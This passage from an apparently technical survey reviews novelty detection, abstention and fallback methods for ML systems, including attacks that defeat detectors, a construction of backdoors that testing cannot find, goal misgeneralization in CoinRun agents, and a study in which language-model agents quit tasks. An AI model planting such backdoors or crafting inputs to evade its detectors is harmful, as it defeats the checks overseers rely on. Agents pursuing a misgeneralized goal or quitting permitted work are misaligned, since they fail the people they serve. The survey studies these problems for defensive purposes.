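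The SeqRejectron algorithm picks one policy that matches all the training demonstrations. It also picks a small group of other matching policies to check the first. The system acts until one of the checking policies would act differently. Until the system first departs from the expert's actions, it meets the same situations as the expert would, so the expert's recordings show where it needs checking.

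For deterministic policies, the data required grows with 1/ε² and the logarithm of the number of possible policies. If the total cost of an episode is capped, the data required doesn't otherwise depend on the episode's length. Applying Rejectron separately at each step would require data proportional to the square of that length. For policies that choose actions at random, the system adds up small differences in action probabilities and stops when the total becomes too large.

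The researchers trained systems on 30 demonstrations in each of five simulated environments, and let an expert take over when a system stopped. They set the stopping threshold using only the training environment, aiming to stop in at most 5% of episodes there. The table shows what share of the performance gap between the original system and the expert this method closed in the changed environment.

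| Environment | Change | Gap closed | Training-environment episodes stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% more mass | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | Motor torque cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

These experiments don't test the theorem directly, because they used a limited number of trained networks to approximate the set of matching policies. Choosing the checking policies carefully made a clear difference only in Pendulum, where a randomly chosen group left 27% of the gap, compared with 0.2% for SeqRejectron at the same limit on stopping. In the other four environments, random groups and a simple vote among the networks did about as well as SeqRejectron.

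The networks' ability to disagree in the new environment mattered more. In BipedalWalker, networks trained to disagree on the expert's unlabelled recordings closed 51% of the gap, while ordinary copies of the original system, trained on resampled demonstrations, closed 16%.

The recordings are also the main practical obstacle, since they may not exist before deployment. The guarantee limits how often the system stops in the training environment, but after a large change it might stop in nearly every episode. The system can also stop too late. In one version of Space Invaders, handing over late produced worse results than letting the original system continue. When the researchers gave the simulated walker a single shove at the start of an episode, SeqRejectron closed none of the gap, because the situations that followed looked like those in training.

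## Inputs crafted to pass the detector

A detector's miss rate is an average over the novel inputs it was tested on. Premise 2 is that the detector flags the inputs on which the error bound fails. Because an attacker chooses the input, this premise has to hold for every input the attacker could send.

Suppose a detector misses 1% of novel images. An attacker who knows nothing about it and sends 300 novel images at random has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. If the system gets that image wrong, the attacker can send copies of it. An attacker who knows how the detector works can search for a miss directly.

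### Threat models

A threat model specifies what an attacker knows and can do. In most experiments the attacker can change a genuine input only slightly, for example by shifting each pixel's brightness at most 8 levels out of 255. The attacker may try to make the detector accept an unfamiliar image, or flag a familiar one and trigger the fallback unnecessarily. An attacker may also alter a familiar image so that the classifier gets it wrong while the detector still accepts it.

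Other threat models let the attacker send anything, as when spammers cover part of an image with a coloured rectangle. Attackers also differ in what they know. Some target only the classifier, while adaptive attackers also account for the detector. A guarantee has to hold against adaptive attackers, because the operator can't check what an attacker knows.

Good performance on naturally unfamiliar inputs is weak evidence of good performance in any of these cases. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) compared 16 detectors on four ImageNet classifiers. On ordinary unfamiliar images, the detector CADRef had the best average AUROC, 0.87, and seven detectors beat the paper's own, also called TriScore, which scored 0.83. On familiar images altered to fool the classifier, CADRef fell to 0.59 and TriScore came first with 0.66.

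### The record against adaptive attackers

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed all ten of the methods they examined for detecting altered images. Many failed even when the attacker didn't know which detector was in use. Each method relied on a property that was supposed to distinguish altered images from natural ones, but altered images don't inherently have these properties. Since then, researchers have kept testing new detectors against fixed sets of attacks, and the detectors have failed once someone designed an attack specifically for them.

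Recent evaluations are more careful, and their results are mostly poor. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) altered unfamiliar images so that they would pass as familiar to a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Their method, ROSS, adds random noise to an image 25 times, takes the median of the novelty scores, and rates the image as more familiar if those scores vary little. The table shows AUROCs for three limits on how much each pixel can change.

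| Detector | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Energy | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| ROSS with softmax probability | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| ROSS with energy | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.51 |

An AUROC of 0.04 means that an altered unfamiliar image looks more familiar than a genuine familiar one 96% of the time. ROSS prevents this reversal, but at the largest alteration it is barely better than chance, and at a 5% false-alarm rate it misses about 90% of the altered images.

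The noise also makes the detector worse when nobody is attacking. With another base score, the AUROC on unaltered images was 0.91 with very little noise, 0.85 with the amount the researchers chose, and 0.59 with the most they tried. Most of these attacks targeted the base score. Stoica and colleagues' attack on ROSS itself did less damage, which is mildly encouraging, though it may only mean that the attack could be improved.

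TriScore combines three signals from one classifier: the energy score, how close the prediction is to changing, and whether the prediction survives flipping or cropping the image. Catching 95% of the images altered by attacks that did not target the detector would have meant flagging 71% to 89% of ordinary images, depending on the network. Gursoy and Mansard acknowledge that TriScore is not robust to an attacker who targets it. Several standard scores also often failed on the images crafted against TriScore.

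Detectors for other tasks have similar problems. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reports AUROCs of 0.67, 0.63 and 0.55 on three datasets against a fully adaptive attacker. These results are respectable by the standards of the field, but far below what premise 2 requires.

A certificate for false alarms can stay valid throughout an attack that leaves the detector missing almost every outlier. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a detector with such a certificate that updates itself in use. As an attacker made outliers increasingly similar to reference inputs, the certificate held at every step and the average false-alarm rate stayed between 4% and 6%, but the share of outliers detected fell from 61.5% to 0.4%. Some of the outliers may have become so similar to reference inputs that accepting them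 did no harm, but the certificate would hold even if accepting them were harmful.

### Why strong detection claims should be surprising

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that detecting altered images is not much easier than classifying them correctly, at least if computing time is unlimited. Many researchers had turned to detection because it seemed easier.

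A detector is robust on an image x at distance ε if it accepts x with the correct label and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε of x. Tramèr turns any such detector into a classifier that never abstains and is robust at distance ε/2. Given a possibly altered image x̂, the classifier works as follows.

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return the label of that image.
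3. If there is none, guess.

Suppose the attacker moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. The search always finds something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. If the search finds a different image x′, then x′ is also within ε/2 of x̂, so it is within ε of x and the detector's label for it must be correct.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. If someone sends each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because two flips never turn one valid message into the other. It can correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid message.

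The search in step 2 is far too slow for this classifier to be practical on real images. But the classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr argues that robust classifiers are limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power. On CIFAR-10, for example, standard robust training already produces classifiers that label every altered training image correctly but do much worse on new images. A claim to detect altered images at distance ε therefore deserves as much scepticism as a claim to classify them correctly at ε/2.

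Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. One was reported to be 75% accurate on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier that is 75% accurate at 1.45. The best known classifier was 30% accurate at that distance. Another detector was reported to withstand changes larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest image of a different digit. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks. The reduction doesn't prove that any of these claims is false, but other researchers later broke several of the detectors.

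The reduction also works in reverse. Given a classifier robust at ε/2, one can build a detector robust at ε by rejecting any image within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. This detector also rejects unaltered images on which the classifier isn't robust, so it has more false alarms. Detectors and classifiers with proven robustness fit the prediction closely. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier had 39% accuracy for changes of up to 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% for changes of up to 8/255.

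*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) presents a detector that provably refuses every successful attack within a set distance, but also refuses some ordinary inputs. An earlier kind of certified detector is certain to flag only attacks, but it misses some of them.

Tramèr's result requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure for stickers placed on part of an image does not obey it, so the result doesn't cover them. The result also applies to altered versions of familiar images, each of which has a correct label to recover. An image of a new class has no such label, so the result does not rule out a robust detector for new classes.

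### Certified detection of unfamiliar images

Some detectors come with a proof that small changes can't make a given unfamiliar image look familiar. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) flag images on which a classifier has low confidence. They train the classifier so that its confidence provably stays low on every slightly altered version of a given unfamiliar image.

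They compute the bound by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a unit in the network computes 2a − b, and the attacker can move a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this for every unit in every layer gives an upper limit on the final confidence under any permitted change. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, shown to a classifier whose ten classes did not include chimpanzees, the limit was 22.7%, where complete uncertainty would be 10%.

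Training lowers these limits on many sample outliers. The table shows the results with CIFAR-10 as the reference data, CIFAR-100 images as the unfamiliar data, and each pixel changed by at most 1% of the brightness range. The guaranteed AUROC is a proven minimum, whatever the attack.

| Training | Accuracy on familiar images | AUROC without attack | AUROC under attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
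| Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Limits on the easiest 80% of outliers | 90.1% | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Limits on all outliers | 90.1% | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

The guarantee barely reduces accuracy, whereas a classifier certified to be correct on altered familiar images had an accuracy of only 71%. However, it worsens detection of unaltered unfamiliar images, because some sample outliers closely resemble familiar classes, and keeping confidence low around them also lowers confidence on familiar images. When the reference data were photographs of house numbers, which look nothing like the outliers, the guaranteed AUROC was at least 0.97 on every test collection.

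The networks had to be fairly shallow for the bounds to be useful, which limited accuracy on harder tasks. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid this by certifying a small separate network that only judges whether an image is familiar. An ordinary deep classifier chooses the label. The system mixes the classifier's probabilities with a uniform guess, according to how familiar the image seems. If there are K classes, and no permitted change can raise the estimated probability of familiarity above q, the system's confidence is at most

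$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,q+\frac{1}{K}$$

With ten classes and q = 20%, the confidence can't exceed 28%, however badly the attacker has fooled the classifier.

On CIFAR-10, this system was 94.99% accurate, against 95.01% for an ordinary classifier. Its AUROC for detecting images of house numbers was 0.98 without an attack and provably at least 0.53 under attack. The AUROC of outlier exposure fell from 0.97 to zero under attack. With the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 as the reference data, the system's guaranteed AUROC was only 0.20. Meinke and colleagues also found that two earlier defences without certificates were much less robust than their designers had claimed.

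Even with a guaranteed AUROC of 0.53, an operator doesn't know the miss rate at a particular threshold. Meinke and colleagues report that no method, including their own, could give a useful bound on error at a fixed threshold. The certificates also apply only to small changes to the images tested, so an attacker can start from a different image or make a larger change.

### Answering one input at a time

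Rejectron limits errors on a batch even if the adversary knows everything about the system, but it has to see the whole batch before answering. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) removes this requirement. It lets the adversary send any number of inputs, however unusual.

Before the first round, the adversary fixes a distribution P and a correct rule from a known class. Each round then goes as follows.

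1. The adversary decides whether to inject an input of their choice. If not, the input is a random draw from P.
2. The system answers or abstains, without being told where the input came from.
3. The system learns the correct label.

Every wrong answer counts as an error, whether the input is injected or genuine. An abstention counts against the system only if the input was genuine. The system therefore doesn't have to recognise injected inputs, and may answer any it can answer correctly.

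For example, suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label is positive above some unknown cut-off and negative below it. The labels seen so far determine the answer everywhere except in the gap between the highest negative and the lowest positive. If the system could never abstain, an adversary could keep picking numbers from the gap and force an unlimited number of mistakes.

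If P is known, the system can do much better. While the gap has a probability above one in a million under P, the system answers every input. For inputs in the gap, it chooses the answer that would reduce the gap's probability more if it proved wrong. Each mistake then at least halves that probability, so the system makes at most 20 mistakes. Once the probability is one in a million or less, the system abstains on inputs in the gap. Over a million rounds, it should abstain on at most one genuine input on average, however many inputs the adversary injects. The adversary can't cause another mistake by injecting the same input again, because the system has already received its correct label.

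For more complicated rules, Goel and colleagues measure the remaining uncertainty by the probability that several fresh draws from P could still have any combination of labels. Their bound on mistakes and wasted abstentions grows with d² log T, where d is the VC dimension and T is the number of rounds. In *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026), Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues reduced d² to d by combining these probabilities into one weighted total that shrinks by at least a quarter with every mistake. With d = 10 and a million rounds, the newer bound allows about 480 mistakes and an average of two wasted abstentions.

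Not knowing P makes the problem much harder. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proved that the total number of errors and abstentions on genuine inputs must then grow at least as fast as √T, even for some classes with a VC dimension of 1. A version of the paper's example with a million rounds has 1,000 blocks of 1,000 inputs. Each block draws from its own 1,000 items, of which one, chosen at random, is positive. One block is genuine and the adversary injected the others, but they all look alike. Until a block's positive item turns up, answering "negative" has about a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and abstaining has a one in 1,000 chance of wasting a genuine input. The expected total is at least about 370, whatever the system does.

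In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, Yu and Blanchard (2026) gave the first method for unknown P that works for every class of finite VC dimension, provided the adversary chooses all injections in advance. Blanchard and colleagues then found the best possible trade-off for this case. For any α from 0 to 1, the system can keep mistakes to order $T^{\alpha}$ and wasted abstentions to order $dT^{1-\alpha}$. Ignoring constants, with d = 1 and a million rounds, it could make 1,000 of each (α = 1/2), or about 32 mistakes and 32,000 wasted abstentions (α = 1/4).

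Bounds exist for linear classifiers and some other structured classes when the adversary reacts to the system's answers. For a linear classifier with $p$ features, the bound on abstentions over $T$ rounds contains a factor of $p^5\log^5 T$. With ten features and a million rounds, this factor is about 50 billion, far more than the number of rounds, so the bound is useless at that scale.

These theorems come closest to establishing premise 2 against an unrestricted attacker, but they assume that the system is told about its mistakes. A human fallback supplies labels for the inputs on which the system abstains, but errors on the inputs it answers can go unnoticed. As in PQ learning, the correct rule must also belong to the known class and never change. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), a thesis, allows random errors in the labels, but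 only for simple cut-off rules and a known P. It also corrects part of Goel and colleagues' argument for unknown P. Because the adversary chooses where the mistakes happen, even twenty in a million rounds may be too many.

### Undetectable backdoors

So far the attacker has controlled only the inputs. An attacker who trains the model can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a secret trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, testing cannot in practice find some backdoors.

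Their construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model gives the same output as one without the backdoor unless fine details of the input encode a valid signature for the rest of it. Then it gives the answer the attacker chose. Whoever holds the key can trigger the backdoor by slightly changing almost any input.

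A tester who can only run the model would have to find an input on which its output differs from the honest model's. Such an input contains a valid signature, so any efficient way to find one would also be an efficient way to forge signatures. Secure signatures exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers generally assume that one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

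Random testing is very unlikely to find a triggered input either. If one input in $2^{128}$ contained a valid signature, running a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have given about one chance in a trillion of finding one. The PAC-style bound from ordinary testing remains correct for P, where triggered inputs almost never occur.

Someone who can read the model's code and weights might notice the signature check. For certain simple models built on random features, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues describe another backdoor that is undetectable even with full access to the weights and training data. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. This result doesn't cover modern deep networks, and it assumes that certain problems underlying much of modern cryptography, such as a version of "learning with errors", are hard to solve.

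A separate novelty detector might still flag a triggered input, but the trigger can be small enough to pass for camera noise. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also discuss adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers, a defence that requires no detection. This can destroy a small trigger, but it works only if the noise is large compared with the attacker's change and the model still answers correctly with the noise added.

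## What the system does after a flag

Premise 4 is that the fallback is safe. In the error budget, a detector reduced errors only if the fallback was wrong on fewer than about 2% of flagged inputs. Whether a fallback can meet such a limit depends on the kind of fallback and the situation when it takes over.

### Four kinds of fallback

| Fallback | What happens | When it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | The system gives no answer | The user can manage without one |
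| Deferring | A person decides | A competent person can reply in time |
| Simpler controller | A more cautious program takes over | Its own assumptions hold and it takes over early enough |
| Stopping | The system takes no further action | The situation stays safe when nobody acts |

Abstaining does no harm when the task is to name a squirrel, but it delays treatment when the task is to read an emergency scan. It is harder still for a system that is already moving. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs six seconds and 90 metres to stop, and if it stops in a fast lane, it becomes a hazard.

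Stopping can also do harm when an agent is halfway through a task. If it has withdrawn money from one account but not yet paid it into another, stopping may be worse than either finishing or never starting. *Embodied Science* (2026), a paper on AI agents that run laboratory experiments, points out that physical actions permanently change materials and instruments, so nobody can roll them back like a failed computation. For example, an agent that stops after switching on a heater leaves it on. The paper proposes checking whole plans in light of what the agent has already done, because steps that are individually permitted can be dangerous in combination. Designers therefore have to provide safe fallbacks and keep the system from reaching any point without one.

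### SODA-MPC: switching to a cautious controller

*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) describes a complete system of this kind for a car approaching a pedestrian. In model predictive control (MPC), a controller plans several seconds ahead, carries out the beginning of the plan, then plans again with new observations.

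1. Ten small neural networks each predict the pedestrian's next position from the previous 14.
2. The novelty score measures how far the ten predictions spread out, in the direction where they differ most. (Formally, it is the largest singular value of their covariance matrix.)
3. The researchers computed this score for 100 calibration points, one from each of 100 recorded crossings, and set the threshold at the 97th-lowest score. By the usual ranking argument, the false-alarm rate is 4/101, or about 4%.
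4. While the score stays below the threshold, the car avoids the position that the networks predict on average.
5. When the score passes the threshold, the car ignores the networks and avoids every place the pedestrian could reach at a maximum speed of 4.5 metres per second.

The controller replans about every 0.2 seconds and returns to the ordinary plan if the score falls again. The cautious plan is very restrictive because, after one second, the places a pedestrian could reach form a circle 9 metres across, which is wider than the 7.2-metre simulated road.

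In ten of the simulations, the pedestrian crossed normally. In ten others, which the researchers call "insurance fraud", the pedestrian behaved normally for 1.3 seconds and then ran at the car. The full system had no collisions and got past the pedestrian in 60% of the normal crossings. A car that always relied on the networks got past in 70% but collided in the fraud case. A car that always used the cautious controller avoided collisions but consistently failed to reach its destination. Here, the detector therefore lets the car be less cautious when the pedestrian is behaving normally.

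The theory guarantees the false-alarm rate as an average over calibration sets. For one calibration set in ten, the true rate is above about 6.6%. The argument also has a gap, because the networks were trained on the remaining points of the same 100 crossings that supplied the calibration points. Their predictions may spread out less on the calibration points than on a new pedestrian, which would cause extra false alarms. The effect was probably small, since the detector flagged 12 of 270 normal checks, or 4.4%.

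The other guarantee is that the car avoids a collision after the switch, provided the pedestrian never exceeds the assumed speed and there is still a path around the whole area the pedestrian could reach. If the switch comes too late, there may be no such path.

The theory does not guarantee that the switch comes in time. In the tests, the detector flagged 210 of 230 checks made after the pedestrian's behaviour changed. All 20 misses came in the first two checks after the change, a delay of roughly half a second. At its starting speed of 10 metres per second, the car travels about 5 metres in that time. The pedestrian started about 40 metres away, so the car still had plenty of room. Ten simulations without a collision are also weak evidence. By the same calculation as for 300 flawless tests, they rule out only collision rates above 26%, and only for this one kind of strange behaviour.

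Contreras and colleagues also tested the detector on Trajectron++, a much larger prediction model, with recordings of real traffic. The detector flagged 91.7% of the altered pedestrian paths, but also 13.9% of the ordinary ones. Each check still had a false-alarm rate of about 4%, but a path counted as flagged if any check along it raised a flag. No controller acted on these flags, so the test did not measure their effect on collisions.

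### Plaut's case for asking for help

Benjamin Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* sets out a research programme based on the same two steps, detecting unfamiliar situations and then acting cautiously. He considers distribution shift inevitable, because no training set can cover a world that keeps changing. He also argues that better generalisation can't fully solve the problem. For example, a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter might later find a vase in the way. It can't tell from its training data whether breaking the vase would be bad, good or neutral, so someone has to tell it.

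There are too few people to watch every system, and they react too slowly to check every action, so we can't rely on constant human supervision to settle such questions. Plaut therefore wants agents that recognise when they need supervision, ask for it, and act cautiously until help arrives.

Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees try every action and keep what works. This approach fails if one action is fatal. If one of two untried actions leads to permanent success and the other to permanent failure, an agent that can learn only by trying them has to guess. Any guarantee must therefore assume another source of information, such as a mentor or a known safe action.

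### Avoiding catastrophe with a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that an agent with a mentor can avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. In each of T rounds, the agent receives an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows the right action. Let μ_t(x, y) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t when the agent takes action y on input x. The chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round is the product of these chances. The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own.

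This measure is demanding because it requires the total extra risk to approach zero. Ordinary learning theory requires only that the average loss per round approach zero, which allows any number of disasters if there are enough rounds.

The main assumption, called local generalization, is that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If π is the mentor's policy, then for some constant L and all inputs x and x′,

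$$|\mu_t(x,\pi(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi(x'))|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

This is not enough by itself. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the interval is divided into 10,000 sections, each with its own safe action. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, where with L = 1 it causes a catastrophe with probability 1/20,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It will guess wrong in about 450,000 rounds, at an average risk of 1/40,000 each, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000. The mentor would certainly have avoided it. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every algorithm whose query rate falls to zero eventually does this badly.

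The positive result therefore also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. A finite VC dimension d is enough if no region of inputs is more than 1/σ times as probable as it would be under a uniform distribution, which is another cap on a density ratio. If an adversary can choose the inputs freely, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension. This requirement is stricter, and even the class of simple cut-offs between 0 and 1 does not meet it.

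The algorithm combines two rules.

1. It uses a standard method called Hedge, which gives every candidate policy a weight and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor. To get feedback, it asks the mentor at random in a small share of rounds. In other rounds, it picks a policy at random according to the weights.
2. Before acting on that policy's choice, it looks for the nearest recorded input on which the mentor took the same action. If that input is more than a set distance away, it asks the mentor instead.

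Hedge limits how often the agent's action differs from the mentor's. The distance rule limits how much each difference can cost, because the mentor took the same action in a very similar situation. With n numbers per input, and with D as the largest distance between any two inputs, the bounds are

$$\text{regret}=O\!\left(\frac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}}\log T\right)$$

$$\text{queries}=O\!\left(T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}\Big(\frac{d}{\sigma}\log T+D^{\,n}\Big)\right)$$

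Regret and the share of rounds with a query both approach zero as T grows, but very slowly when n is large. Ignoring constants and the factors in brackets, that share falls to one in ten after a million rounds if n is 1, and after $10^{42}$ rounds if n is 10.

The agent never has to observe how dangerous its actions were. The sequential methods of Goel and others needed the correct label after every round, while this agent learns only by asking the mentor. But its safety is relative to the mentor's, as with michaelcohen's pessimistic agent, so Plaut and colleagues suggest avoiding applications that lack a mentor who is almost always safe.

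Plaut reports a later extension to environments where actions affect future situations and nobody can reset the agent. In these environments, the average shortfall from the mentor's reward and the query rate both approach zero. He concedes that the algorithm needs exact distances between situations, which is unrealistic, and he doesn't intend it for practical use.

### A safe fallback and no mentor

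Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with an action that is always safe. In each round, the agent either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it learned earlier. If it commits, it can earn at most 1 but lose any amount. If it abstains, it doesn't learn what committing would have earned. The origin represents a completely familiar input, where committing is known to be beneficial. Rewards change by at most L per unit of distance, so the possible loss grows steadily as inputs become less familiar.

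Caution is necessary in this setting because an agent that always commits in the first round can have an infinite expected loss if extreme inputs are common enough that the average distance from the origin is infinite. But caution can't always succeed. Suppose every input lies at distance T, and committing either gains 1 every time or loses LT − 1 every time. One attempt would reveal which, but if committing is bad, that attempt loses about as much as the agent could have gained over the whole series.

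The algorithm abstains on every input further than ln T from the origin, or about 14 when the number of rounds T is a million. It divides the space inside that radius into small cubes and commits in each one until it has evidence that committing there does harm. For independent inputs from any fixed distribution, the average regret per round approaches zero, but again slowly. With a single feature and a million rounds, the main term of the regret bound is about 1.9 million without its constants, while an agent that always abstained would lose at most a million.

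The algorithm also learns by causing limited harm. It treats a loss as acceptable if enough later rounds could make up for it, so Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is catastrophic for every T. This standard is reasonable for financial losses but not for a patient's death. The theorem also assumes that a safe action is available (premise 4) and gives no reason to believe it. The car at speed, for example, may have no way to abstain and receive 0.

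### Asking too late in CoinRun

Both theorems let the agent measure how unfamiliar a situation is. In practice, agents often ask for help at the wrong moment, as experiments with the video game CoinRun show. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. Many agents skilfully avoided the obstacles but ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had learned to go right, which during training had always earned the same reward as getting the coin.

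Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let such an agent ask for help from a second agent trained on the moved coins. They tested five rules for when to ask based on the agent's uncertainty about its next move, and two based on an anomaly detector, Deep SVDD, applied to either the screen image or the agent's internal features. Every rule improved the results. But under the uncertainty rules, the agent mostly asked for help at the far wall, after it had already passed the coin. Asking at random moments did clearly better than the uncertainty rules and about as well as the anomaly detector.

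To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more rules on the test levels themselves, which a real operator couldn't do. The rule given the screen image asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The rule given the agent's features asked more often when the coin was absent (13.4%) than when it was present (6.1%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. The agent's features apparently didn't represent the coin, like those of the classifier that couldn't tell dogs from cats.

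In later experiments that Plaut describes, the mentor kept control for the rest of the level once the agent had asked for help. Sophisticated detectors, including ensembles and Deep SVDD, did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask. Two simple rules did best. Under one, the agent asks when its most probable move has a low probability. Under the other, it asks with a small fixed probability at every step, so the rule depends only on time. At 1% per step, the agent asks in about 40% of levels that take 50 steps and in almost all that take 500. An agent that has missed the coin keeps playing long after a successful one would have finished, so it is more likely to ask. The project also covered a maze game, and Plaut concludes overall that a simple time-based rule beat the sophisticated detectors.

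This rule works because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wrong goal were dangerous, an agent that asked only after failing for a while would ask too late, as Plaut points out.

### Letting language-model agents quit

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested a fallback that needs no detector or mentor in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*. They gave 12 language models 144 tasks involving simulated tools such as bank accounts, door locks and medical records. The instructions were well-meant but left out something important. In one task, a user asks an agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

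One added prompt allowed the model to quit at any time. A longer one required it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm from any available action or needed more information to act safely. A separate language model rated safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Safety rose by an average of 0.17 with the short prompt and 0.40 with the longer one, which lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

That small loss is partly a product of averaging. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness, while the open-weight ones mostly seldom quit and became slightly more helpful. Results for individual models varied widely:

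| Model | Tasks quit | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

The models also had little helpfulness to lose, since they averaged only 1.0 out of 3 without the prompt. Every task contained a trap, so the experiment doesn't show how often the prompt would make an agent abandon ordinary work, the subject of premise 3. Plaut adds that a prompt urging the model to be careful, without mentioning quitting, might have worked as well, but the researchers had not yet tested one.

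Quitting is a good response to the Bitcoin task because nothing irreversible has happened yet. The full prompt also told models not to quit if they could safely gather more information first. But it treated quitting as safe, and an agent halfway through a transaction would need instructions for undoing or completing it.

### People as the fallback

The mentors in these theorems and games answer at once and never tire, but a human reviewer can handle only so many flags. If a system receives 10,000 inputs an hour and flags 1% of them, and each flag takes two minutes to review, four reviewers can keep up. If a new scanner raises the false-alarm rate to 9%, as in the earlier example, the service needs 30 reviewers. Demand for reviewers rises most when conditions change, which is also when their judgement matters most. Plaut accepts that asking for help may become impractical if there are too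 many agents per supervisor. He argues that nobody should deploy high-stakes agents without at least partial supervision, but expects commercial pressure to lead companies to do so anyway.

A person may also reply too slowly. In the car simulation, the pedestrian became a danger within a couple of seconds, too fast for a remote operator to assess the scene. A system that defers to a person in such cases needs a second fallback until they reply, and that fallback has to be safe without human help.

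People may also rely on the system too much to be an effective check. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Plaut cites the US National Transportation Safety Board's finding that the car couldn't recognise a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. The Board also found that the safety driver, who was there to take over, had been looking at a phone. Reviewers may also become inattentive when novel inputs are rare, because nearly every flag they check is a false alarm. Their accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor guide to their accuracy on flagged ones, which can be unfamiliar to them too.

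Abstention can affect some groups much more than others. A false-alarm rate of 1% is an average over P. If a group makes up 5% of P and all the false alarms fall on it, the detector flags 20% of that group's inputs. This worry is realistic because groups that are rare in the training data tend to look unusual to a detector, and the system often serves them worse. Plaut cites a 2021 study by Kärkkäinen and Joo, which found that face classifiers trained mostly on white faces performed poorly on other faces, while the same kind of model trained on balanced data did better and more evenly. Whether being flagged harms people depends on the fallback. A careful human decision might be an improvement, but a refusal or a long wait would repeat the unequal treatment that Goldwasser and others warned about.

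An operator could give every group the same false-alarm rate by calibrating a separate threshold for each. If one group's ordinary inputs tend to have high novelty scores, however, its threshold has to be higher, and the detector will miss more of that group's novel inputs. Fewer people in the group would then be refused unnecessarily, but more would receive wrong answers.

### An agent that doesn't want help

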